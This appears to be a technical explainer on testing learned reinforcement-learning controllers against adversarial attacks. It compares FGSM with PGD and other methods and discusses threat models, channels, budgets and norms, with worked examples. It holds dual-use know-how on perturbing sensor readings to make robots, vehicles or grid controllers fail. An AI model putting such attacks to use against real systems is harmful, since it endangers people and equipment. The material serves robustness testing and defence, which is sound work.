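# Testing the robustness of learned controllers: which attacks to run beyond the fast gradient sign method

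## What a learned controller is and what a gradient-sign attack tests

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions at every time step. Learned controllers balance walking robots, fly drones, steer vehicles and regulate voltage in power networks. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts the network to increase later rewards. Small, deliberately chosen errors in the readings can make such a network act badly, so engineers test controllers by attacking them. The usual first test, and often the only one, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a perturbation of the readings from a single gradient.

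### The control loop

A learned controller might, for example, have to keep a drone at a fixed height. The drone's true state is its height and vertical speed. Sensors measure both, and the controller receives these measurements as its observation, which may differ from the true state. The policy maps the observation to an action, here a motor thrust. The dynamics (gravity, air, the drone's mass) then determine the next true state from the current one and the thrust, and the loop repeats a fraction of a second later.

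The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The return is the total reward over one episode, which is one run from start to finish or crash. The discounted total is mostly used in theorems, though test results are often reported as the undiscounted sum.

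A controller's mistake affects what happens next, unlike an image classifier's. One bad thrust leaves the drone lower and falling faster, and every later observation and action starts from there. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. In open ground, the controller can still recover when an attacker wipes out nearly all the information in the observation, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing practically impossible. The number of actions an attack changes is therefore a poor measure of its severity, because a hundred wrong actions in the open may do less damage than one on the bridge.

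### The sign attack, term by term

Goodfellow and colleagues devised FGSM in 2014 for image classifiers. For a controller, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a software library for robustness tests, write it as

õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L(π, o))

Here o is the clean observation, õ is the observation the controller receives, and L is a loss that the attacker wants to raise. The gradient ∇ₒ L holds one slope for each component of the observation, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. The attack then moves every component by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

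The choice of the loss L depends on the kind of action. Unlike a classifier's test image, which has a correct label, a drone's observation isn't labelled with the correct thrust. For discrete actions (left, right, fire), the usual workaround is to treat the controller's most probable action a* as correct. The loss is then −log π(a* | o), and raising it makes a* less probable. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes another testing tool, points out that this assumes the attacked policy is optimal. If the policy is bad, the assumption is wrong and the attack can improve performance. Mohan and colleagues attacked a poorly trained controller for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and its score under FGSM was 1.28 times the clean score. They warn against reading that as robustness, since the perturbation acted as useful noise on a weak controller.

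When actions are continuous, such as a thrust or a steering angle, there is no top-scoring action for the attack to make less likely, so it needs a different objective. One option is to lower the return estimated by a critic, a second network that predicts the return to expect after a given action in a given state. Schott and colleagues pass the critic's gradient back through the controller to the observation, which gives the direction that most reduces the estimated return. They scale this gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, so their attack is a close variant of FGSM. It can be no better than the critic's estimates. Another option is to increase the distance between the attacked action and the clean one, but a single gradient step from the clean observation then fails. The distance there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero too. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning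 against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes this problem for its own version of the loss. The attacker has to start from a random nearby point or aim for a chosen target action instead.

None of these difficulties arises for a linear controller. Consider a cart on a rail with position error x1 and velocity x2, and the controller u = −(1.2 x1 + 0.4 x2), where u is the push on the cart. The attacker can change each reading by at most ε = 0.1. To make u as high as possible, the attacker takes the gradient of u, which is (−1.2, −0.4), keeps the signs, and subtracts 0.1 from both readings. This raises the action by 0.1 × (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.16. With the cart at rest at x1 = 0.5, the controller receives 0.4 and −0.1 and pushes with −0.44 instead of −0.60. This is the exact one-step maximum, because changing a reading can raise the action by at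 most 0.1 times the size of its weight, and the sign attack achieves that for both readings. Random errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 would typically shift the action by about 0.07.

FGSM is no longer exact when the controller is a neural network, because the network is nonlinear. The gradient describes the controller only near the clean observation, but FGSM moves the full distance ε. Suppose that near o = 0 a controller's action follows u = o − 8o², and an attacker with ε = 0.1 wants to increase u. The slope at zero is 1, so FGSM adds 0.1 to o, which raises u by 0.02. Adding 0.0625 would have raised it by 0.031. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is designed to handle this kind of curvature by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each.

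Even for the linear controller, FGSM is exact only for a single action. Suppose the cart has unit mass and no friction, and the controller acts continuously. If the attacker constantly subtracts 0.1 from both readings, the cart settles 0.16 / 1.2 ≈ 0.13 away from its target. If the attacker instead flips the signs whenever the cart changes direction, so that the error always pushes the cart the way it is already moving, the cart ends up swinging 0.47 to either side. Both attacks shift every action by the same 0.16, but the swinging attack is the true worst case for the cart's position. The FGSM formula doesn't lead to this attack because it doesn't include later steps.

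### Where the practice comes from

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to controllers. They tested it on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with policies trained by three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value, while trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) train a network that outputs action probabilities. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the return over ten runs. Picking the highest-valued action gives DQN's policy a zero gradient almost everywhere, so they converted the values into probabilities to compute the attack.

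In the white-box setting, where the attacker has the controller's weights, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the return by half or more in many cases. DQN policies were the most vulnerable. Such small changes can have a large effect because the attack chooses their signs so that their effects on the output add up. The network's input was four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the network were linear and every weight had size 0.01, the attack would shift the output by 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224 ≈ 0.28. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.0017.

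Huang and colleagues also observe, as a sign of how faint the attack is, that these perturbed frames are indistinguishable from the originals once converted to ordinary 8-bit images. One grey level is 1/255 ≈ 0.004, so rounding removes a change of 0.001. The attacker therefore has to alter the numbers that enter the network directly, because changing the scene or the stored image would not work. The same experiments included a version that concentrates the same total budget on a few pixels, which produced the largest drops in performance. In Pong, it drew a false ball below the real one.

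In the black-box setting, the attacker computed the perturbation on a different policy for the same game and applied it to the target. In the easier variant, the attacker knew the target's architecture and training algorithm but not its random starting weights. In the harder one, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. The attacks reduced the return less when the attacker knew less, but in most games even perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm reduced it significantly, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

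*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) later reported equally large drops in score when undefended DQN controllers were attacked with a single gradient step at ε = 0.004. The average score fell from 20.2 to −21, the lowest possible, in Pong, from 33 to 0 in Freeway, and from 95.9 to 7.4 in Boxing.

These results show that undefended controllers are fragile, and a weak attack is enough to show this when it succeeds. Huang and colleagues chose FGSM for exploratory research because it takes little compute, acknowledging that this somewhat lowers the success rate. But if the same attack does little damage to a controller, that doesn't show the controller is robust, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

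### The worst case, and why an attack only bounds it from above

Defining robustness requires a definition of the worst case. Zhang and colleagues supplied the standard one in 2020, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process an attacker h and, for each state s, a set B(s) of false states that the attacker may report. In their experiments B(s) is the ε-ball around s, which contains every state whose components each lie within ε of the true ones. At each step the attacker replaces s with h(s), and the policy chooses its action from π(a | h(s)), but the next state still follows from the true s. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a satellite fix. An error in the fix can steer the car into a wall even though it doesn't change the actual position of the car or the wall.

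A partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model for noisy sensors, does not cover this case. It fixes the probability of each observation in advance, but here the probabilities depend on the attacker's choices (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026, *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*).

For a fixed controller without memory, the worst-case value V of a state satisfies

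V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

In words, the attacker picks the false state ŝ for which the resulting actions give the lowest sum of immediate reward and worst-case value from then on. The term γ V(s′) is what FGSM lacks. It puts a loss on the present action in place of the whole bracket, and then takes one linear step on that loss. (A controller with memory fits the equation only if its memory counts as part of the state. Memory can also help the defence, since Kaplowitz and colleagues argue that a controller can earn more by detecting patterns in the sequence of false observations.)

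The definition also covers failures that have nothing to do with neural networks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an optimal policy for a small grid world as a table and let the attacker misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent reached its goal when there was no attacker, but repeatedly walked into a trap under the worst-case attacker. FGSM cannot find this weakness because a table has no input gradient.

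For long tasks, theory gives little assurance that the return is safe when perturbations barely change the controller's actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss in value is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward. The bound therefore allows a one-percent change in the probabilities to cause a loss of 198 times the largest reward, which is almost the entire gap of 200 times between the best and worst conceivable discounted returns.

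The worst-case return is the lowest return that any attacker within the budget can cause. FGSM is one such attacker, so the return under FGSM is an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error over a finite number of episodes. The same holds for any other attack within the budget, and the bound is exact only if the attack is optimal. A low return therefore shows that the controller can be made to fail, but a high return shows only that the attack tested did not cause a failure.

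A weak attack can greatly understate how much performance a controller can lose. Zhang and colleagues attacked the same controller for a simulated two-legged walker in three ways, each with a budget of ε = 0.05. Its average return was 4,620 without an attack. A gradient attack that used the value estimates from the controller's own training lowered this to 4,589, a loss of under one percent. Random noise did slightly more harm, lowering it to 4,480. When they trained a new critic for the attack, the return dropped to 914.

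FGSM can make a controller look more robust than it is in the same way. In the LunarLander tests by Mohan and colleagues, a continuous-action controller kept 0.967 of its clean score under FGSM and 0.590 under PGD, averaged over budgets up to 0.05. FGSM did more damage to their DQN controller, which kept 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD. This can happen because both attacks raise a loss for the present step, and a higher loss need not mean a lower return. The attack that takes more computation is therefore not guaranteed to give the tighter bound.

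A controller trained against FGSM can still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) reports that a power-grid controller exposed to FGSM perturbations throughout training still allowed substantially more voltage violations when the attack was PGD. A lower bound on worst-case performance requires a proof that covers every attack within the budget. *CROP* (2021) and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) compute such bounds for controllers whose decisions they first smooth with random noise.

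## Stating what the attacker can change, how much, and why

A bound on the worst-case return, whether from an attack or a proof, applies only to one kind of attacker, so the tester has to describe that attacker first. This description, the threat model, specifies which channel the attacker acts through, what it knows, when it acts, what it wants, and how large its changes may be.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) specified all five choices for their attack on a walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A version of this controller was used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The attacker's goal was to make the robot fall. It could change the forward and sideways velocity commands by up to 0.5 m/s, the turning command by up to 0.5 rad/s, each angle of the robot's estimated orientation by up to 3°, and the forces on its feet by up to 15 newtons.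 It acted at every control step, 0.02 seconds apart. It received the same observations as the controller and learned by trial and error in simulation, without using the controller's gradients.

### Channel

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty control tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter the control loop: the observation, the action or the environment. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses nearly the same division. A tester needs a slightly finer division, because each channel has its own set of attacks.

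| Channel | What the attacker changes | Natural unit of the budget | Attack families that exercise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The numbers that enter the network, including the pixels of a frame | Error per reading: metres, degrees, grey levels | FGSM, PGD and other gradient attacks; gradient-free search; learned adversaries; sensor spoofing |
| Camera scene | Objects and surfaces in view of the camera | Size and position of the altered area | Visual attacks, such as printed patches |
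| Command | The speed, heading or target that the controller must follow | m/s, rad/s, metres | Learned adversaries; gradient-free search |
| Action | The controller's output on its way to the motors | Share of the actuator's range | Gradient attacks on actions; learned adversaries |
| Dynamics | Mass, friction, wind, pushes | Kilograms, newtons | Search over physical parameters; learned adversaries that apply forces |
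| Other agents | The behaviour of another robot, vehicle or person | That agent's ordinary physical limits | Adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to make the controller fail |

The usual FGSM test covers only the first row, and it often perturbs readings that an attacker couldn't reach. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study of a mobile robot that steers by camera and lidar, assumes an attacker who can influence the images but not the lidar readings. That attacker corrupts training data, but the same restriction makes sense for attacks on a finished controller. In code, the restriction is a mask that sets the perturbation to zero on every reading the attacker can't change.

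Testing the channels one at a time can miss failures. Shi and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each channel and each combination of channels. Within the ranges above, no attacker limited to commands, orientation errors or forces alone could make the robot fall, but every attacker with two or more of these channels could.

### Knowledge

The survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) places a grey-box attacker between the white-box and black-box attackers. A grey-box attacker might, for example, observe states and rewards but not know the training algorithm.

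These labels are too coarse for planning a test. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements separately: the controller's gradients, its critic, permission to query the controller, a written safety specification, recorded demonstrations, and an environment to practise in. An attack that pushes the action as far as possible from the clean one needs gradients but no critic. An attacker who trains a substitute controller and transfers perturbations from it needs neither, but typically needs to query the original. In one example from *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker trains a deep Q-network (DQN) as a substitute for an unknown controller trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO).

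Fan and colleagues then built an attack that needed only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and practice in a matching environment, with no gradients, critic or queries. They tested it on five simulated tasks with three budgets each. In 12 of the 15 combinations, it caused more safety violations than any other attack with the same access, and in 7 of those 12 it also beat attacks that used the controller's own critics. Keeping the weights secret may therefore protect a controller less than its owner expects, and an attack that uses more information isn't necessarily a stronger test.

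### Timing

Most published tests perturb every observation. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) argues that a perturbation's effectiveness depends on when it is applied, and looks for attacks that lower the reward while altering as few observations as possible. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) treats frequency as part of the attacker's budget, for example by allowing one altered frame in every N.

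In the slowest-changing attacks, the attacker picks one disturbance, such as lower friction, and keeps it for the whole episode. Schott and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that these attacks can miss weaknesses that only a well-timed disturbance exposes, whereas choosing the worst disturbance at every step can be too pessimistic.

A rate limit lies between these extremes. Shi and colleagues let each quantity change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error takes 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3° and 0.4 seconds to go from −3° to 3°. They also penalised abrupt changes when training the attacker, because without the penalty it jumped between extreme values, which real estimation errors seldom do. The attack on the cart in the previous section relies on such jumps, since it flips the sign of its error whenever the cart turns round.

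Computing time also limits a real attacker. This limit is easy to overlook in simulation because the simulated clock stops while the attack computes. The attack by Fan and colleagues takes 25 gradient steps for each observation. Against a controller that acts 50 times a second, that leaves at most 0.8 milliseconds per step.

### Goal

The most common goal of an attack is to lower the controller's return. This is a poor choice when the danger is a rare accident, because rewards mostly measure how well the controller does its task. Shi and colleagues trained one attacker on the negative of a walking controller's reward. The attacker learned to make the robot track its commanded speed badly and strain its motors, but the robot did not fall. Another attacker, with the same channels and budget but rewarded for making the robot fall, succeeded.

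Attacks can also cause safety violations without any loss of reward, as in earlier work that Fan and colleagues cite. They also warn against counting violations only per episode. Suppose a controller violates a limit on 10% of its steps in a 300-step episode, which makes 30 violations. Under attack, it violates the limit on half its steps but crashes after 40, so the count drops to 20 even though the controller is behaving far less safely. Fan and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate per step and how often episodes end early.

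Some attackers want a particular outcome, such as making the controller take a chosen action or reach a chosen state. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack* describes an attack of the second kind, which plans a sequence of actions leading to a target state and then perturbs the observations so that the controller takes those actions.

The attacker's goal differs from the loss that the attack optimises. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, offers five losses, including changing the action distribution, lowering the estimated value and disturbing the model's internal representation. Each loss is only a stand-in for harm, so the tester still has to measure the return or the violations.

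### Budget: from ε to metres

In tests on simulated robots, ε usually applies to normalised observations, in which each reading has had its mean subtracted and has then been divided by its standard deviation. Converting back takes one multiplication per channel:

largest change = ε × standard deviation of the channel

If a vehicle's position reading has a standard deviation of 4 m and its turning rate has one of 0.2 rad/s (illustrative figures), then setting ε = 0.15 on normalised readings lets the attacker shift the position by up to 0.6 m and the turning rate by up to 0.03 rad/s. Setting ε = 0.15 on the raw readings instead makes the limits 0.15 m and 0.15 rad/s, so the position limit is a quarter as large and the turning-rate limit is five times as large. Zhang and colleagues set ε on normalised states for their simulated robots, while Fan and colleagues set it on raw readings.

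Normalised budgets also have a weakness, because the standard deviation measures how much a quantity varied during training, which has little to do with how wrong its sensor can be. A vehicle that trained on a long road gets a large position budget even if its satellite receiver is accurate. Zhang and colleagues used budgets from 0.05 for a two-legged walker to 1.5 for a simple reaching arm. If normalisation divides by the standard deviation, a budget of 1.5 allows an error of up to one and a half standard deviations on every reading.

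Measured sensor errors give a better basis for the limits. Shi and colleagues compared their robot's orientation estimate with a motion-capture system on flat indoor ground and found peak errors of almost 3°, which supports their 3° limit. They did not alter the joint angles because modern joint encoders have negligible errors. The exact orientation limit mattered in a version of the attack without the foot forces, which they could also run on the real robot. The robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3° but not with errors of up to 2°, both in simulation and in reality.

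### Budget: norms

A budget also needs a rule for combining the changes to different readings. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change, so a limit of ε allows every reading to move by ε at once. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an l2 limit, a large change to one reading reduces how much the others can change.

The same budget allows a much larger perturbation when it limits each reading separately than when it limits the l2 length of the whole perturbation. If an attacker moves all n readings by ε, the perturbation has l2 length ε√n. For ε = 0.15, this is 0.62 for the walker, which has 17 readings, and 1.58 for a simulated four-legged robot with 111. An attacker who spreads an l2 budget of 0.15 evenly over 111 readings can move each by only 0.014.

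For a linear controller, the largest shift in the action is ε times the sum of the absolute weights under an l-infinity budget, and ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights under an l2 budget. The cart controller from the previous section has weights of 1.2 and 0.4, so with ε = 0.1 the largest shifts are 0.16 and about 0.13. With 111 equal weights, an l-infinity attacker could shift the action more than ten times as far as an l2 attacker with the same ε.

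The software library by Mohan and colleagues constrains attacks by the l-infinity norm when actions are discrete and by the l2 norm when they are continuous. A discrete and a continuous controller tested there at ε = 0.05 therefore face different budgets, and their scores don't show which one is more robust. This can be missed because the ε values match.

A budget can also cover several time steps. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) limits the total change an attacker can make to the actions over a planning horizon. If the total is 5 units over 50 steps, the attacker can change the action by 0.1 at every step or by 1 at each of five critical steps. A per-step limit of 0.1 would rule out the second plan.

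Neither norm accounts for whether the false readings are consistent with each other. An attacker allowed to change height and vertical speed independently can report that a drone is gaining height while its vertical speed is negative. A simple consistency check would catch this, so a controller with one faces a smaller set of attacks than the norm suggests.

### Budgets that are too large

An attacker with an unlimited budget can report any state, which makes the test trivial. Even a far smaller budget can allow attacks more extreme than anything the system could encounter. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-newton push on a 50-kilogram robot, which would accelerate it at about twenty times gravity.

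Schott and colleagues identify a less obvious limit. An attack can be so strong that the task becomes unsolvable even for an optimal controller that has adapted to it. Where that happens depends on the state, as in their example of the narrow bridge, so no single ε is right everywhere. They propose to restrict the attacker to reward-preserving attacks. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving for action a in state s if

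Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Each Q is the best return that a controller adapted to the conditions can still achieve after that action. The three conditions are attack ξ, the worst attack in the budget, and no attack. If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, an adapted controller must still be able to achieve a return of at least 68 under the attack. Any attack in the budget qualifies when α = 0, while α = 1 allows only attacks that don't reduce the best return an adapted controller can achieve.

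The method splits each perturbation into a direction and a size. An existing attack, such as a gradient on the critic, supplies the direction. To choose the size, a separate network learns to predict the return after an attack of a given size in a given state. At each step, the method tries 40 sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest whose predicted return stays above the threshold. During training, it then samples sizes that are nearly always below that value. Optimal adapted controllers are unavailable in practice, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the controller being trained instead. The threshold therefore reflects the return that copy can still achieve, which may be less than the best possible.

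The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each run started from the same trained controller and continued training against attacks of constant, random, or reward-preserving size. The resulting controllers were tested at l2 magnitudes from 0 to 0.2. Those trained at one constant magnitude did well at that magnitude but lost much of their robustness at clearly smaller or larger ones. Training with random magnitudes gave broader robustness, and reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 did better still at most magnitudes. The experiment covered only one task, with three training runs per setting, and the test attacks were random directions or single gradient steps, so a stronger attack might change the ranking.

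The result for constant magnitudes is the most useful one for a tester, because it means a test at one ε overstates the robustness of a controller trained at that ε. Evaluating over a grid of magnitudes avoids this. The definition also suggests checking the upper end of the grid by training a new controller against the attack at that magnitude. If the new controller copes, a low score for the original points to a weakness that training could have removed. Otherwise, the low score may only reflect an impossible task.

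### Whether a worst-case attacker has to be realistic

Many of these tests assume an attacker who can read the weights and rewrite every observation, but critics reply that hardly anyone can do this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection rather than control, cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who saw no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade a detector. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a car's camera records only by acting in the world. They cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

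The attack by Fan and colleagues weakens the objection about knowledge, since recordings of normal operation were enough to mount it. The objection about access still stands, because their attacker sees and alters every reading at every step.

Defenders of worst-case tests argue that the tests are useful even if no attacker exists. Zhang and colleagues interpret the adversary as the worst case of measurement noise or estimation error. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) likewise assumes full access to the weights to understand how robust the model is. A position error of 0.6 m that steers a vehicle into a wall does the same harm whether an attacker or a reflected satellite signal caused it. On this view, a worst-case test bounds the harm from any error of that size.

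The worst-case return limits the harm an attacker can do, but an attack gives only an upper bound on that return, so surviving one attack puts no limit on the harm another could do.

A successful attack is also weak evidence of how often such errors occur naturally. Shi and colleagues pushed a simpler walking controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis and saw no falls in 1,000 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Their trained attacker made the same controller fall every time within the same limits. Real errors can be more dangerous than random ones, because a drifting estimate stays wrong in one direction for many steps. Because their attack resembles a recorded error curve, Shi and colleagues argue that the risk in operation is not negligible, but they did not measure how often such errors occur.

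For security, a white-box failure shows that the controller is fragile, but not that an outsider could exploit it. Showing that an outsider could requires an attack restricted to the access an outsider would have, and a pass under such an attack covers only attackers with that access or less. For safety, the same white-box failure is enough to reject any argument of the form "the sensor error stays below 3°, so the robot is safe". A pass shows only that the attacks in the test found no failure at that size. Even a proof of robustness covers only errors inside the budget, and a spoofed satellite position can lie far outside it.

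## Iterative gradient attacks on each observation

The most common iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which replaces FGSM's single gradient step with many small ones. Madry and colleagues made it the standard test for image classifiers in 2017. Like FGSM, PGD treats each time step separately, searching for the false observation that most raises a chosen loss at that moment.

### The steps of PGD

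PGD repeats one update K times:

oₖ₊₁ = Π( oₖ + α · sign(∇L(oₖ)) )

Here oₖ is the perturbed observation after k steps, α is the step size, and L is the loss the attacker wants to raise. The projection Π moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed point. For an l-infinity budget, it clips each reading to within ε of its true value. For an l2 budget, it shortens the whole perturbation to length ε. Steps under an l2 budget usually follow the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs.

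A common setting is K = 10 steps of size α = ε/10. *ARB4WM* uses it, and it is the default in the RoAd-RL library by Mohan and colleagues. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) also uses it for most of its tests on simple control tasks and video games.

On the curved controller from the first section, u = o − 8o², FGSM with ε = 0.1 raised u by 0.02, while the largest possible increase was 0.03125. PGD with steps of 0.01 moves o up to 0.07, just past the peak at 0.0625, and then alternates between 0.06 and 0.07. After ten steps it stops at 0.06, where u has risen by 0.0312, almost the maximum.

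Doubling the budget to ε = 0.2 causes problems for both attacks. FGSM jumps to 0.2, where u is 0.12 lower than at the start, so the attack pushes the action the wrong way. PGD now takes steps of 0.02 and stops at 0.08, where u is only 0.0288 higher than at the start. This increase is smaller than with half the budget, even though PGD passed through 0.06 on the way. Keeping the best point visited, instead of the last one, avoids this loss. Smaller steps also help, but the attack then needs more of them.

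The product K × α limits how far the attack can move each reading. Ten steps of ε/10 add up to exactly ε, so an attack that starts at the clean observation never leaves the budget and the projection has no effect. A reading moves by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. If the sign is positive at seven steps and negative at three, the reading ends 0.4ε from its clean value, whereas FGSM would have moved it by ε.

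PGD can also start from a random point inside the budget. The loss may have several peaks, and PGD tends to climb the nearest one, so different starting points can lead to different results. A reading that starts at one edge of the budget has to move 2ε to reach the other, so a random start calls for a greater total step length. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used ten steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.05, which covers this distance.

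With restarts, the attacker runs the search from several random points and keeps the result with the highest loss. Nie and colleagues also ran two attacks that need less computation because they take only one gradient step from each of several starting points. One keeps the first result that changes the controller's action, and the other keeps the result with the lowest estimated value. Restarts multiply the number of gradients the attacker must compute. Ten steps and five restarts on 50 episodes of 1,000 time steps require 2.5 million gradients, compared with 50,000 for FGSM.

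The gradient also has to pass through any processing between the sensor and the network. *ARB4WM* tested controllers that first compressed their camera frames as JPEGs or smoothed them with a median filter. Both defences recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored them, but less when the attacker computed gradients through the defence or an approximation of it.

### Momentum, sparse and minimum-perturbation attacks

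Momentum attacks step along a running sum of gradients:

gₖ₊₁ = μ gₖ + ∇L(oₖ) / ‖∇L(oₖ)‖₁

The attack then moves by α along the signs of gₖ₊₁. The factor μ, often close to 1, sets the weight of earlier gradients. Gradient components that flip sign at every step partly cancel in the sum, so the attack follows the more persistent directions. The Nesterov variant computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, in the direction of the accumulated momentum.

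Momentum is most useful when the attacker computes perturbations on one controller and applies them to another. *ARB4WM* did this with four controllers on a simple reaching task. Averaged over the budgets, perturbations computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE left the other controllers with about 24% of the maximum score, while those computed on Dreamer left the others with about 45%. The choice of controller used to compute the perturbations therefore made a large difference, even though the controllers were closely related.

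Sparse attacks change only a few readings. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack starts from the Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the effect of each input on each output. In its original form, for classifiers, the attacker picks a target output t and gives each input i a score:

Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂oᵢ) × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂oᵢ|

An input's score is zero unless increasing that input raises the target output and lowers the sum of the other outputs. The attack changes the highest-scoring inputs, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats.

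An engineer can use a sparse attack to find which sensor to protect first. For the cart controller with weights 1.2 and 0.4, an attacker who changes only the position reading by 0.1 shifts the action by 0.12, which is three quarters of the shift from changing both readings. The version in RoAd-RL changes two readings per iteration by default. Different iterations can pick different readings, so four iterations could change all eight readings of the LunarLander task. A test meant to represent one compromised sensor therefore needs a limit on the total number of readings changed across all iterations.

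Minimum-perturbation attacks turn the problem round. Instead of fixing ε and looking for the most harm, they look for the smallest perturbation that changes the action. Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers, also from 2017, minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( z_best(o + δ) − z_other(o + δ), 0 )

where δ is the perturbation, z_best is the score of the action that the controller would normally take, and z_other is the highest score among the alternatives. The second term becomes zero once another action catches up. The constant c sets how much the change of action matters relative to the size of the perturbation, and the attacker tries several values to find the smallest perturbation that works.

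The result is a distance for each observation rather than a return. Nie and colleagues define a controller's robust radius at a state as the size of the largest l-infinity ball around that state in which its action stays the same. The largest change a successful attack makes to any reading is an upper bound on this radius. They also built a network in which no action score can change by more than the largest change in any reading. Since the best action's score can fall while another's rises, the radius is at least half the gap between the two highest scores. If the gap is 0.10 and an attack succeeds with a largest change of 0.08, the radius lies between 0.05 and 0.08.

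If the radius is larger than ε at every state the controller reaches, no attack within ε can change its behaviour. A smaller radius doesn't prove that the controller is in danger, since the alternative action may be just as good. When actions are continuous, almost any perturbation changes the action a little, so the tester has to specify how large a change counts, such as a steering error of five degrees.

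### The objective matters as much as the optimiser

PGD increases whatever loss the tester chooses. Nie and colleagues used MinBest, the simplest choice for discrete actions. It is the loss −log π(a* | õ) from the first section, where a* is the controller's preferred action. MinBest does not control which action replaces a*, and the replacement may be almost as good.

MinQ takes the consequences into account, using a critic Q(o, a). For continuous actions, the attacker looks for the false observation whose resulting action has the lowest value in the true situation:

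minimise Q(o, π(õ))

For discrete actions, the attacker finds the action with the lowest value and then makes the controller more likely to choose it. Only the controller should receive the false observation õ. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier version of this attack also gave õ to the critic, and they found the corrected version more successful.

MinQ needs an accurate critic with informative gradients. It also doesn't apply directly to controllers trained by methods such as PPO, whose critic V(o) evaluates situations rather than actions. Lowering V(õ) is a poor substitute because an observation that looks bad need not cause a bad action. For example, a false observation that a drone is about to hit the ground has a low value, but the extra thrust it triggers may do little harm if the drone is actually at a safe height.

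MaxDiff, which Zhang and colleagues call the maximal action difference attack, needs no critic. It makes the action distribution as different as possible from the clean one, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

maximise D_KL( π(· | o) ‖ π(· | õ) )

It works for both discrete and continuous actions. Many continuous controllers output a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and a fixed standard deviation σ. For a one-dimensional action, the divergence is then (μ(o) − μ(õ))² / (2σ²). The two means are equal at the clean observation, so the gradient there is zero, as it was for the action distance in the first section. The attack therefore needs a random start. Zhang and colleagues instead use Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient steps.

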